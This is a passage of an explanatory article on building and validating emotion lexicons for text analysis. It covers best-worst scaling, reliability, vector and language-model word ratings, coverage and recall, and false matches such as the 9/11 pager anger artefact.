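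They guess that "evokes" makes people think of their own experiences, while "associated with" makes them think of what is widely accepted. Someone who was bitten as a child may find that *dog* evokes fear and still know that most people like dogs. If they are right, people agree more when asked about "associated with" because they are reporting a shared convention rather than their own reactions. The resulting labels suit a count of emotion words in public writing, but they are weaker evidence of how a particular reader feels.

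### Merging the senses of a word

The synonym question produces separate labels for each sense of a word, which a plain word lookup can't use. The later version of EmoLex therefore has one entry per word. Mohammad started with about 24,200 word-sense pairs and gave each of the roughly 14,200 words every emotion labeled for any of its senses.

Suppose the workers connect *shout* with anger when it means scolding and with no emotion when it means letting someone know. Combining the labels from both senses gives *shout* the label anger, so a friendly offer like "give me a shout if you need help" counts as angry. A word with more senses can collect more labels. If *fire* suggested fear as a blaze, anger and sadness as a dismissal, and joy as something to sit beside, each occurrence would add one to the count for each of the four emotions, though no actual use of the word would express them all.

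Combining the labels from all of a word's senses keeps every association that might apply, but it also produces false matches. A lexicon builder who cared more about precision could keep only the labels for the most common sense, or weight each sense by how often it occurs. Both methods require sense frequencies, which vary by subject. In a camping guide *fire* refers to flames, but in a personnel file it often means to dismiss someone.

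### Best-worst scaling

Lexicons with scores need finer judgements than yes or no. The obvious method is to have people rate each word on a scale, such as 1 to 9, and average their ratings. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) point out in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* that one person may rate *good* 7 and another 8, and that some people avoid the ends of the scale. The same person's ratings also vary. When workers in the study rated the same term twice, a few minutes to a few days apart, 37% of the second ratings differed from the first, by an average of 1.27 points on a scale from −4 to 4.

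Best-worst scaling, which Jordan Louviere developed around 1990, replaces the numbers with comparisons. A worker sees four words, say *banquet*, *furniture*, *lazy* and *funeral*, and picks the most positive and the most negative. Picking *banquet* and *funeral* settles five of the six possible pairs. *Banquet* ranks above the other three, and *furniture* and *lazy* both rank above *funeral*. Only the order of *furniture* and *lazy* stays open, and comparisons with other words will help to place them. The score is a simple count:

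score = (times picked as highest − times picked as lowest) / times judged

In *Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance*, Mohammad (2018) used this method to build the first version of the NRC VAD Lexicon. He made twice as many sets of four as there were words, so each word appeared in about eight sets, and about six people judged each set. If people chose *banquet* as the most positive word in 30 of its 48 judgements and the most negative in 2, its score would be (30 − 2)/48, or 0.58, which converts to 0.79 on that version's 0-to-1 scale.

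Kappa is unsuitable here because disagreement between workers is part of the measurement. If half the workers pick *furious* as the angriest word and half pick *enraged*, the two words correctly get similar scores. *Word Affect Intensities* (2017) therefore reports split-half reliability, the correlation between scores computed from two random halves of the answers.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared the two methods on the same 3,207 terms, with the same number of annotations for each method. Half the terms were single words and half were short phrases with a negation, a modal verb such as *might*, or an adverb of degree such as *very*.

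| Terms | Split-half, best-worst | Split-half, rating scale | Correlation between the methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,207 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Single words | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Positive phrases with a negation | 0.79 | 0.17 | −0.05 |

For single words, which make up most lexicons, the choice of method hardly matters if there is money for twenty ratings per word. When money is short, best-worst scaling is worth using because it reached a reliability of 0.95 with about 30% of the annotations the rating scale needed. It also worked much better in a test of only 83 phrases like *not hurt* and *nothing wrong*, where the rating scale was close to useless.

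### One lexicon, two methods

For the second version of the NRC VAD Lexicon, Mohammad went back to a rating scale. Workers placed each new term on a seven-point scale from −3 to 3, with about eight usable ratings per term. Mohammad averaged the ratings, converted them to a range from −1 to 1 and added them to the existing entries. The split-half reliabilities compare as follows, with Warriner and colleagues' earlier ratings for reference:

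| Ratings | Method | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warriner and colleagues | 9-point scale | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| NRC VAD, first version | best-worst | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| NRC VAD, terms added in 2025 | 7-point scale | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

A rating scale ranks first, which is surprising given the earlier experiment. But the bottom two rows describe different words, and a correlation rises when the words differ more from one another. The new instructions may also have helped. They told workers to choose "the options that most English speakers will agree with", which encourages people to set aside their own reactions, as the wording "associated with" did for EmoLex.

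Joining the two sets of scores is a problem because zero means something different in each. In every best-worst judgement, workers pick one word as highest and one as lowest, so if they judge all words equally often, the scores must average exactly zero whatever words are on the list. On the seven-point scale, workers chose zero when a word had no positive or negative feeling for them. In a list of mostly pleasant words, a neutral word would therefore score below zero by the best-worst method but zero on the seven-point scale. Rescaling both sets of scores to the same end points doesn't remove this difference.

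The mismatch can be roughly estimated from the experiment with 3,207 terms. Kiritchenko and Mohammad converted both sets of scores to a range from 0 to 1 and found that the two methods differed by an average of 0.08 per term with twenty annotations each, and by 0.10 with five. These averages equal 0.16 and 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1. Many of the differences for individual terms have opposite signs and cancel out in the mean of a long text, leaving only a shift shared by all the new entries. If the new scores were all 0.1 too high, and new entries supplied 5% of the matches in one text and 25% in another, the second text would score 0.02 too high in pleasantness relative to the first.

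That is too small to matter when comparing a wedding speech with an obituary, but it could matter if a trend over several decades amounts to only a few hundredths. The risk is greatest when one text has many more rare words or multiword expressions than the other, because most of those are new entries. The simplest check is to repeat the analysis using only the words in the first version. A more thorough fix would be to have people rate several hundred of the old words on the new scale, then use the two sets of scores to convert between the scales.

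### What high reliability leaves open

Two lexicons can each have fairly reliable scores and still disagree, most clearly on dominance. The reliability of the dominance scores is 0.77 in Warriner and colleagues' lexicon and 0.90 in the first NRC VAD Lexicon. If both measured the same thing and differed only by random error, they should correlate at about √(0.77 × 0.90), or 0.83, but Mohammad found a correlation of 0.33. The correlations were higher for valence (0.81) and arousal (0.62).

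Noise can't explain a gap that wide, so the two lists must be measuring partly different things, probably largely because the raters were asked different questions. Warriner and colleagues asked people how they felt while reading a word, whereas Mohammad asked which words are associated with power or control. A tyrant is powerful, but a person reading the word *tyrant* may feel controlled. Warriner's dominance scores also correlate more strongly with valence (0.71) than Mohammad's do (0.48). A researcher who finds that one politician's speeches are more "dominant" than another's should therefore check whether the result holds with both lists.

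Split-half reliability can't detect a bias that all the raters share, because both halves of the ratings come from the same group of people answering the same question. About 95% of the raters for the 2025 terms lived in the United States, and their average age was 34. If they all find a word more negative than older British readers do, the two halves will still agree.

A high correlation for a whole list can also hide unreliable scores in parts of it, as it did for the negated phrases in Kiritchenko and Mohammad's experiment. Even a careless rater puts *funeral* below *banquet*, so a list full of such easy contrasts will have a high correlation.

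People rated the words without any surrounding text, which is the most important limitation for text analysis. Mohammad told them to rate an ambiguous word by its predominant sense. More raters would make the valence score for *hug* more precise, but the word would still get the same affectionate score in a sentence about a pipeline that hugs a state border. A split-half correlation of 0.99 means that new raters from the same population would give nearly the same scores to the same isolated words. To find out whether those scores also describe a passage, researchers need people to read passages.

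### Scores from word vectors

Human ratings are slow to collect, so builders have long tried to compute scores for words that nobody has rated. WordNet-Affect did this by copying labels from seed words to their synonyms. Later methods use word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a program computes from the words that appear near a given word in a large collection of text. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors.

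The earliest approach gave an unrated word the average score of the rated words with the closest vectors. Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Updating the German Psycholinguistic Word Toolbox with AI-Generated Estimates*, put the correlations of such estimates with human ratings at 0.59 to 0.79, too low for detailed work. Accuracy improved when researchers fitted a regression instead:

score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b_d x_d

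Here x₁ to x_d are the numbers in the word's vector, and the program sets the weights b so that the formula matches the known ratings as closely as possible. The formula can then score any word that has a vector. A fair test uses words left out of the fitting. *Language-based affect assessments capture experiment-induced changes beyond rating scales* reports such a test for models trained on Warriner and colleagues' ratings, with correlations of 0.83 for valence and 0.62 for arousal.

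The scores depend on the text used to build the word vectors. *Child's play* computed valence by comparing each word with a set of label words. The results correlated with adults' ratings at 0.63 to 0.74 when the vectors were built from writing for adults, and at 0.36 to 0.58 when they were built from writing for children. Opposites are also a known difficulty. People write about *love* and *hate* in similar sentences, so the two words can have similar vectors despite their different valence. An averaging method is affected most, because it assumes that words with similar vectors have similar valence.

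### Scores from language models

A language model can rate words directly. The researcher describes the scale, usually adds a few example words for each end, and asks for only a number. Many systems also report the probability of each possible answer, which allows a finer score. If the model gives a probability of 0.1 to the answer 6, 0.6 to 7 and 0.3 to 8, the weighted average is 7.2.

*Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions* compares ratings from GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, with three lists of human ratings: Warriner's, the first NRC VAD Lexicon, and the Glasgow norms, which cover about 5,500 English words.

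| Lists compared | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Warriner and Glasgow | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| Warriner and NRC VAD | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Glasgow and NRC VAD | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o and Warriner | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o and Glasgow | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o and NRC VAD | 0.87 | 0.81 |

For valence, the model's ratings agree with each human list about as well as the lists agree with one another. For arousal, they often agree better, mainly because the human lists agree poorly with one another. (The figures for Warriner and NRC VAD are a little higher than those Mohammad reported.) One explanation is that a model trained on the writing of millions of people approximates an average opinion with less random error than twenty raters. Another is that the lists were in its training data. Warriner's ratings have been online since 2013, and a model that memorised part of them would match them without being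 able to rate a new word.

Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025), in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, count this contamination among the method's main risks. They recommend testing a model on ratings that cannot have been in its training data, ideally several thousand new ones, and advise against publishing model-made scores without any human check. The human ratings for about 10,000 multiword expressions in Mohammad's *Breaking Bad* (2025) could serve as a test. They appeared after GPT-4o's release, though newer models may well have trained on them.

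Other studies also find that models match human ratings more closely for valence than for arousal. Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, had GPT-4o rate the words in ANEW. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.90 for valence, 0.79 for arousal, and around 0.9 for categories such as happiness, fear and disgust. In German, Conde, Martínez and colleagues found that valence ratings from the smaller GPT-4o-mini correlated with human ratings at above 0.75, and mostly above 0.8. The correlations were lower for arousal, where the best older estimates from word vectors did slightly better than the model. Conde, González and colleagues (2025), in *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, compared eight models with the Glasgow norms and found a weaker match for dominance than for valence or arousal. Human ratings of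 dominance also vary the most between lists, so a better model may not improve that match by much.

The choice of model matters most for arousal. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten openly available models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 properties, five times each. They divided the variation in the ratings into variation shared by all models, the tendency of some models to rate everything high or low, differences in how individual models rate particular words, and random noise. The differences over particular words made up 4.8% of the variation for valence and 22.6% for arousal. Two researchers who use different models would thus get similar valence lists but noticeably different arousal lists. Some of the difference may come from the prompt, which followed Warriner's original wording and made 1 the most excited and 9 the calmest. A model that sometimes applied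 the more usual scale, with 9 as the most excited, would produce ratings that differed from the other models'. Averaged over all 14 properties, which include taste and humour as well as emotion, the models' correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.48 to 0.67.

Model ratings also go wrong in ways that a correlation doesn't reveal. Ogg and colleagues found that repeated runs of a model vary less than people do on every scale they tested, so the spread across runs can't show which words people disagree about. Conde, Grandury and colleagues report that a model may skip a taboo word in a long list, which puts every later score against the wrong word. Earlier words in a conversation can also influence later scores, so they send each word as a separate request. They also cite a finding that GPT-4 rates opposites as too similar in meaning, a problem that word vectors share.

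Most of these results come from models released in 2024 and 2025. Newer models may rate words better, but their training data is also more likely to include the published lists, so a higher correlation with an old list is weak evidence of improvement.

Builders who use a model to fill gaps in a human lexicon face the same joining problem as NRC VAD. GPT-4o's valence scores correlate with Warriner's at 0.90 but are distributed quite differently, and its arousal scores are more spread out and generally lower. Adding the arousal scores unchanged would make texts with many words that people hadn't rated look calmer than they are. Converting both sets of scores to ranks before joining them reduces the problem if the builder ranks the same words in both. Otherwise, a batch of mostly dull, rare words would get the same range of ranks as a batch of common emotional ones.

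## Coverage: emotion that the list does not register

A word's score affects the result only if the text uses the word. Researchers call the amount that a lexicon takes in its coverage, but they use the term for three different quantities:

- Type coverage is the share of a language's distinct words that appear on the list.
- Token coverage is the share of the running words in a corpus that appear on the list.
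- Recall, applied to coverage, is the share of emotional passages that the program flags.

Type coverage, the share of a language's distinct words that a lexicon lists, depends on how many words the language has. The familiarity survey behind the newest NRC VAD entries included 62,000 English words. EmoLex's 14,182 words could cover at most 23% of a vocabulary that size, and the roughly 45,000 single words in NRC VAD's second version could cover at most 72%.

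High type and token coverage can go with low recall. Suppose the following five messages are a whole corpus, and their 25 types are the whole language:

| Message | Emotion that readers see | Emotion word on the list |
|---|---|---|
| I am furious with the bank. | anger | *furious* |
| My brother emptied the account and left. | anger | none |
| The doctor closed the door and sat down. | fear | none |
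| Her chair is still at the table. | sadness | none |
| The bank opens at nine. | none | none |

Suppose also that a lexicon has an entry for every word except *emptied* and *nine*, but links only *furious* to an emotion. Its type coverage is 23/25, or 92%, and its token coverage is 31/33, or 94%. It flags one of the four emotional messages, so its recall is 25%. Adding the two missing words would raise type and token coverage to 100% but leave recall at 25%, because neither word suggests an emotion.

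A very short list can also have good recall. *A (Psycho-)Linguistically Motivated Scheme for Annotating and Exploring Emotions* (Etienne, Battistelli and Lecorvé, 2022) cites a study of Reddit comments in which gratitude was closely tied to the word *thanks* and amusement to *lol*, while grief and nervousness had no such word. A list containing only *thanks* might therefore find much of the gratitude on Reddit, whereas a long list of grief words could miss most of the grief.

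Recall is the hardest of the three to measure. Precision can be measured by reading only the passages the program flagged, but recall also requires reading a sample of those it didn't flag. Suppose a program flags 80 of 1,000 posts as angry and readers agree about 60 of them. If readers then find 9 angry posts in a random sample of 200 from the 920 unflagged posts, about 41 of the unflagged posts are likely to be angry. Estimated recall is therefore 60 out of 101, or 59%.

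### Missing words

Emotional passages go unflagged for several reasons, and some are easier to fix than others.

| Kind of miss | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Rare synonym | *doleful*, where the list has only *sad* | add words from a thesaurus |
| Inflection | *wept*, where the list has only *weep* | reduce words to dictionary forms |
| Misspelling | *angrey* | correct the spelling or add the variant |
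| Slang | *gutted*, British slang for very disappointed | add words from the corpus |
| New word | *gaslighting* | update the list |
| Emoji | a crying face | add it, and keep symbols when splitting the text |
| Specialist word | *dysphoric* in a psychiatrist's notes | add words from the field |
| Multiword expression | *over the moon* | add the phrase |
| Described situation | a chair still at the table | none within a word list |

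Omitting rare synonyms from a list affects its counts least, because those words seldom appear in text. Omitting inflections can affect the counts much more if the program looks up words exactly as written, because it then misses many common past tenses and plurals. Mohammad warns in *Best Practices* that a specialist field may have common terms that even the largest lists lack.

A list that nobody updates misses words that become common after it was built. When Mohammad extended the NRC VAD Lexicon in 2025, he added *quarantine*, *lockdown*, *deepfake* and *gaslighting*, which had all become more common since the first version in 2018. A program can also miss emoji, even if they are on the list. If it keeps only letters when it splits a text into tokens, it deletes the crying face emoji before the lookup starts.

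Slang and typos also trouble other methods. In *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection*, Alvarez-Gonzalez, Kaltenbrunner and Gómez (2021) tested ready-made word vectors on posts from Vent, a social network whose users label their own posts with a feeling. The vectors did worse than simple word counts, and the researchers suspect that the vectors represented slang, typos and the network's own vocabulary poorly.

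A researcher can find many of these gaps by listing the most frequent words in the corpus that are not in the lexicon. This will catch slang, misspellings, emoji and technical terms, but not emotion conveyed through phrases or descriptions of situations, because the individual words are ordinary and may already be in the lexicon.

### Phrases whose words look neutral

The phrase *rock bottom* is bleak, although neither *rock* nor *bottom* names a feeling. A program that looks up single words will miss the emotion in such a phrase or, if *rock* has its own score, include that unrelated score in its average.

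In Mohammad's 2025 ratings of about 10,000 multiword expressions, most phrases in each of the three largest groups had a clearly positive or negative valence. Noun compounds such as *death spiral* made up 48% of the expressions, followed by idioms and other fixed expressions, then verbs with a particle. The share with a clear valence ranged from 63% to 69% and was highest for idioms and fixed expressions. Negative phrases outnumbered positive ones in all three groups.

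Mohammad compared the phrases with their parts by taking the 8,330 two-word expressions and sorting each word into one of seven valence classes, from very negative to very positive. Phrases with more positive words were more positive on average, and it hardly mattered which of the two words was the positive one. The average valence of the words is therefore a reasonable first guess at the valence of the phrase.

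Guessing a phrase's valence from its words fails most visibly when both words are neutral. Mohammad puts negative phrases made of two neutral words at 4.79% and positive ones at 1.66%. Two neutral words produced a larger number of negative phrases than any other of the 49 possible pairings of word classes, including those with a negative word. If the percentages are shares of all the two-word phrases, they amount to about 400 negative and 140 positive phrases. If they are shares of the negative and the positive phrases separately, the counts are smaller. Either way, the percentages leave out phrases whose words suggest the opposite valence, so they understate how often the words mislead. The words were a weaker guide to a phrase's arousal and dominance than to its valence.

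Adding phrases to a lexicon helps, but the lookup has to change too. The program should search for the longest phrase first, so that it scores *rock bottom* once and does not also score *rock*. It must also accept other forms of the verb and any possessive in the middle, or an entry for *make someone's day* won't match "you made my day". Coverage of phrases remains far behind coverage of words. Mohammad's 10,000 phrases are only about a sixth of the collection he drew on, though the ones he left out are rarer. His *From Trial by Fire to Sleep like a Baby* has since extended the ratings to more than 20,000 phrases, but only for anxiety.

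### How often writers name an emotion

Lists of words or phrases miss emotion that a writer implies through a detail, such as an empty chair at a table. How much this matters depends on how often writers imply emotions rather than name them.

The most direct estimate comes from French. Etienne, Battistelli and Lecorvé had six annotators mark every expression of emotion in 1,594 texts, nearly all of them news articles and most of them written for children aged 6 to 14. The annotators found 6,790 expressions and recorded how each one conveyed its emotion:

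| How the text conveys the emotion | Example | News | Fiction | All texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names it | *afraid*, *happy* | 28.6% | 14.7% | 24.8% |
| Describes behaviour | crying, smiling | 23.7% | 14.6% | 21.3% |
| Displays it in the wording | "oh", an exclamation mark | 15.0% | 36.5% | 20.9% |
| Describes a situation | receiving a present | 32.7% | 34.2% | 33.0% |

A perfect list of emotion names would have matched a quarter of these expressions. A broader list that included *cry* and *present* would have matched more of them, but also more mentions of birthdays and shopping trips that expressed no emotion.

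Fiction names a smaller share of its emotions than news does. If a news article and a novel contained equally many expressions of emotion, a count of emotion names would make the novel look about half as emotional, though the fiction figures come from only 17 texts. The shares also differ by emotion. The texts named fear in 40.4% of cases, but they most often conveyed anger through behaviour (48.4%), sadness through situations (47.5%) and surprise through the wording (60.8%). Anger was more common than fear in these texts, but a count of names could easily reverse the order.

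Recall also depends on the size of the passage, because a single word that names an emotion is enough to flag the whole passage. One article in the corpus describes a girl called Inès whose building is close to collapse. The walls crack, she is very frightened, she thinks the house will fall on her, her sentence trails off, she whispers, and she curls up on the sofa. Only the second of these six expressions names fear.

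Recall should therefore be higher for longer passages, though a single sentence is too short to gain much. *Emotion Identification for French in Written Texts* (Étienne, Battistelli and Lecorvé, 2024) counts the same corpus by sentence. Its figures imply that about 28% of emotional sentences contain an emotion name, barely more than the share of individual expressions that are emotion names, because most emotional sentences contain only one expression.

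They also tested Emotaix, a French emotion lexicon, on these sentences. They measured its performance by F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1 and is high only if both are high. Emotaix scored 0.45 at finding emotional sentences, against 0.75 for a neural network they had trained on the corpus. It scored 0.56 at finding sentences that name an emotion, but 0.04 at finding those that describe emotional behaviour, even though it has a separate list of behaviour terms. It did nearly as well as the network in one task, identifying the emotion in sentences that name one (0.43 against 0.47).

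The evidence from English is less direct. Casel, Heindl and Klinger (2021), in *Emotion Recognition under Consideration of the Emotion Component Process Model*, annotated 2,041 tweets that ended in a hashtag such as #anger or #joy. Apart from the hashtag, 75% of the tweets evaluated an event and 32% described a feeling, either with an emotion name ("Feelin a bit sad tonight") or without one ("I felt so bad"). Someone who is about to type #sadness has less need to write *sad* in the tweet, so ordinary tweets might name emotions more often. Descriptions of feelings were rarer in a sample of fiction than in the tweets, which agrees with the French result.

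Speakers also hint at emotion. Researchers who study medical consultations call these hints cues and distinguish them from explicit statements of emotion. *Concerns voiced by patients and GPs' responses during psychosocial visits* gives "I feel very anxious" as an explicit statement and "I cannot stand it anymore" as a cue. *Patient Expression of Emotions and Neurologist Responses in First Multiple Sclerosis Consultations* lists other cues, including swearing, metaphors and reports of feeling weak or dizzy. Sighs and sobs are also cues, but a transcript may omit them.

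Words do carry much of the emotion in some data. Alvarez-Gonzalez, Kaltenbrunner and Gómez also used GoEmotions, a set of 58,000 Reddit comments that readers had labelled with emotions. A model that used only word counts found 61% of the labels with 48% precision, and one built on BERT, a neural network that takes context into account, found 62% with 53% precision. However, the word-count model learned a weight for every word from labelled comments of the same kind, which an off-the-shelf lexicon cannot do. GoEmotions also includes only comments on which at least two readers agreed, which probably excluded many with subtler emotion.

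### Passages written without emotion words

Michael Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 192 short scenes for *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) to test what happens when a text contains no emotion names. Each scene is meant to evoke one of Plutchik's eight emotions at high intensity. There are four scenes for each emotion in each of six settings, such as financial betrayal or medical failure. A scene about rage could not use *furious*, *fury* or even "lost his temper".

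Each scene has a neutral version with the same characters, objects and setting, and roughly the same length. In one pair, a father looks at the statement for his daughter's college fund. In the rage version, the balance is zero, his brother's signature is on six withdrawals, and the father keeps picking up the phone and putting it down. In the neutral version, the fund has grown by 4%, the six transactions are automatic deposits, and he enters the figures in a spreadsheet.

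Keeman ran three programs on the texts:

| Program | Emotional scenes | Neutral twins |
|---|---|---|
| EmoLex, share of words matched | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| EmoLex, share of negative words | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| Contextual classifier, average probability of emotion | 0.44 | 0.24 |

EmoLex matched more words in the neutral texts. In scenes of about 80 words, that is roughly five matches in the story of the stolen college fund and six in the story of the healthy fund. The lexicon also failed to distinguish the eight emotions. Scores in six of its categories did not differ significantly between the emotions, and the weak differences for anger and trust would not remain significant after correcting for eight tests.

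VADER did distinguish the emotional scenes from their twins, but through words such as *block*, *death* and *died*, none of which names an emotion. Its scores often had the wrong sign. The median was slightly positive for rage, grief and loathing, and clearly negative for amazement.

The contextual classifier, a neural network trained on GoEmotions, detected that the scenes were emotional but chose the right emotion for only 5.2% of them. It got 82.5% right on a comparison set of texts with emotion words. Random guessing among its seven labels would give 14.3%. The classifier may have scored lower than that partly because it tended towards disgust whatever the target emotion was. It also gave the scenes an average probability of emotion below one half, so it probably often chose "neutral", which is never correct here. The comparison texts came from another dataset and differ in style and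 content, so emotion words do not explain the whole gap between 5.2% and 82.5%. Inserting one emotion word into each of Keeman's scenes would test their effect more cleanly.

The way the scenes were screened partly determined the EmoLex result. Keeman checked them against a vocabulary drawn partly from EmoLex and rewrote those it flagged, so a list of emotion names was bound to fail. But after screening, 6% of the words still matched EmoLex, mostly ordinary words with emotional associations. These words did not help, although a broad list relies on them when a writer names no emotion.

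The scenes show that such passages are possible, but not how common they are. Keeman wrote all the scenes, in English and in the third person, and relied on his clinical judgement for the intended emotions. The French corpus is better evidence of how often such passages occur.

### The price of a longer list

Adding words to a list can never lower its recall, because every passage it already flags stays flagged. It usually lowers precision. Suppose 100 of 1,000 passages are angry, and a program flags any passage with at least one match. The figures are invented:

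| Anger list | Flagged | Angry | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, such as *rage* | 35 | 28 | 80% | 28% |
| With behaviour added, such as *shout* | 80 | 48 | 60% | 48% |
| With associations added, such as *fight* | 240 | 72 | 30% | 72% |
| With *the* added | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 100% |

If a list flags F passages, T of them correctly, and new words flag f more, t of them correctly, then

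new precision = (T + t) / (F + f)

Adding associations lowers the list's precision whenever t/f is lower than T/F. In the example, the associations add 160 passages, of which 24 are angry, or 15%, well below the list's original precision of 60%. Even when a word has no connection to anger, about 10% of the passages it matches will be angry, because a tenth of all passages are.

Precision usually falls as a list grows because builders start with the clearest words, and each later batch is more loosely connected to the emotion. Adding the word *irate*, an unambiguous phrase, or a common misspelling of *angry* can raise recall with almost no loss of precision, but each adds few matches. The words that add many matches tend to be common ones with several uses.

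Accidental matches are more likely in longer passages. If 2% of ordinary words match the list by accident, and the matches are independent, a 10-word message has an 18% chance of at least one accidental match and an 80-word passage has an 80% chance. Requiring several matches before flagging a passage restores some precision but lowers recall. It would not have helped with Keeman's scenes, since the neutral versions had more matches on average.

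Mohammad suggests in *Best Practices* that researchers sometimes drop weakly associated and highly ambiguous words, partly because weak associations may include more labelling errors. A long list works well for finding posts that someone will read, because the reader can discard false matches. If the program's count is the final result, nobody removes the false matches, so a shorter list is often better.

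## Matches that do not express the emotion

Shortening a list helps only if it removes words that cause false matches, in which a listed word appears in a text that does not express the emotion. Some false matches occur because the word has a second meaning or can be a name. In others, the word has its usual meaning but the sentence cancels it, as in "I was never angry with you." Still others occur because the word should not have been listed under that emotion.

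### Other senses and names

If a list has *shout* under anger, "Give me a shout when you arrive" adds one to the anger count. Mohammad (2020), in *Practical and Ethical Considerations in the Effective use of Emotion and Sentiment Lexicons*, argues that such errors are usually a minor problem because most words have one sense that is far more frequent than the others, and the entries mostly describe that sense. This is probably true of most entries, but it is less reassuring for counts, because the ambiguous words are often the common ones that supply most of the matches.

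EmoLex connects *kind* with joy and trust, which suits "a kind man" but not "What kind of soup is this?" It connects *case* with fear and sadness, so "in that case, I'll have the fish" raises both counts. *Hell Hath No Fury?*, an audit of the lexicon by Zad, Jimenez and Finlayson (2021), reports both entries. It also reports that *buffet* is listed under anger, which fits the verb meaning to strike repeatedly but not the noun for a piece of dining-room furniture.

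Names can be counted as emotion words because most programs change a text to lower case before looking up its words. "Harry closed the window" then contains *harry*, a verb that means to harass. If the list has that verb under anger, the program will overstate the anger in a novel about a boy called Harry, especially in the scenes where he appears most. *Joy*, *Grace* and *Hope* raise the positive counts in the same way. Names of institutions can also affect the score. Matthew Jockers, a literary scholar, tried the sentence "I studied at Leland Stanford Junior University" on several programs. EmoLex scored it as slightly positive, while a Stanford parser that takes grammar into account scored it as negative.

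### Words with a specialist meaning

In specialist writing, a word's usual sense may be one that is unusual elsewhere. Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, measured the effect in 10-Ks, the annual reports that companies listed in the United States must file. They counted the words from the General Inquirer's negative list in 50,115 reports from 1994 to 2008, about 2.5 billion words in all. Finance researchers had been using that list to measure pessimism. It has 2,005 words, or 4,187 with the plurals and other forms that Loughran and McDonald added.

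They judged that 73.8% of the matches were words that are not usually negative in a financial document. The seven most frequent words, *tax*, *costs*, *loss*, *capital*, *cost*, *expense* and *expenses*, made up more than a quarter of all matches, and only *loss* is negative. *Vice* mostly referred to vice-presidents, and *board* to boards of directors.

The 73.8% is a share of occurrences, not of the words on the list. Loughran and McDonald also classified each word once instead of reading each occurrence in context, so every *loss* counts as negative and every *cost* as neutral, even in a sentence about costs running out of control.

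These false matches can distort comparisons between companies because their frequency depends on what a company does. *Mine* is the most common "negative" word in the reports of coal and precious-metal companies, and in one mining company's 1999 report it accounted for over a quarter of all negative matches. Among "negative" words, *cancer* ranks tenth for drug makers and *crude* seventh for oil companies. A researcher who found that "pessimistic" companies behave differently might therefore have found only a difference between mining companies and others.

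Loughran and McDonald went through every word that appeared in at least 5% of the reports and built their own list of 2,337 negative words, about half of which are also on the General Inquirer's list. They then compared the proportion of negative words in each report with the company's share return, relative to the market, over the four trading days from the filing date. Reports with more negative words tended to have lower returns when the words were counted with the new list, but there was no pattern with the General Inquirer's. The new list is clearly better, but its correlation with returns was still tiny, at −0.021 against −0.004 for the old one. Share prices respond to much besides wording, so they are a weak test of either list.

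The new list also has doubtful entries, such as *closing*, which appears in "closing price", and *critical*, which appears in the standard heading "critical accounting policies".

### The September 11 pager messages

*Critical* also produced one of the best-known false results in counting emotion words. In 2009 WikiLeaks published messages sent to American pagers on September 11, 2001, and the psychologists Mitja Back, Albrecht Küfner and Boris Egloff published a LIWC analysis of them in 2010. According to Mainz University's announcement, *Sadness, fear, anger* (2010), the data contained about 573,000 records and 6.4 million words from more than 85,000 pagers. Sadness was not the main reaction, and anxiety came in short bursts, but anger words rose steadily all day and ended almost ten times as frequent as they began. The announcement linked this rise to the discrimination and confrontational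 politics of the years that followed.

Much of the data consisted of technical codes, so Back and colleagues counted only words LIWC recognised. This removed the codes but kept automatic messages written in ordinary English. Pury (2011), in *Automation Can Lead to Confounds in Text Analysis*, searched 280,074 text messages for each of LIWC's anger words and found 16,624 occurrences. Of these, 5,974 (35.9%) came from nearly identical messages to a single pager. Each was a request to reboot a particular machine and included the word "CRITICAL".

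The first of these messages went out at 11:42 a.m., and by 3:30 p.m. the pager was receiving about 46 every five minutes. Other traffic declined in the afternoon, so the reboot messages made up a growing share of the total, reaching about a sixth by the end. This made anger appear to rise. The correlation between time of day and anger words per message was 0.84 with all the messages included, but 0.20 without that one pager.

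Pury's results support part of the original finding, a sudden rise in anger words that morning, but not a steady climb through the day. Messages averaged 0.019 anger words before the first attack and 0.039 afterwards, about twice as many. After that jump, Pury found no clear trend (the correlation with time was 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero).

Back and colleagues conceded the point within days. Miller-McCune's *Sept. 11 Mood Study Based on Texting Is Flawed* quotes their reply that the automatic messages "did distort our findings for anger" but did not affect the results for sadness and anxiety. They also pointed out that Pury's analysis still showed a strong increase after the first attack. Some later accounts leave out that increase. *2.3.9 Dirty*, a section of *Bit by Bit*, a textbook on social research with digital data, reports that removing the pager completely eliminates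 the increase over the day. Removing it does eliminate the climb over the day, but the jump after the first attack remains.

A person might use *critical* in a sense unrelated to anger a few times a day, but a server can do so hundreds of times an hour. Each reboot message gave its own time and machine, so deleting exact duplicates could have left many of them in. Counting messages that differ only in such details once would have removed most of the error, but it would also discard sincere messages that many people word alike, such as "I love you". Social media has the same problem with automated messages on a larger scale. *Emotions in pagers after 9/11*, a set of teaching notes on the case, cites estimates that 9% to 15% of Twitter accounts were bots before the company removed many of them in 2018.

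### When the sentence changes the meaning

In the sentences below, the match is false even though the emotion word often has its ordinary sense.

| Cause | Sentence | Count it wrongly raises |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "I was never angry with you." | anger |
| Intensifier | "That was a bloody good dinner." | anger |
| Hypothetical | "If we miss the train, she'll be furious." | anger |
| Quotation | "The mug said *Happy Birthday*." | joy |
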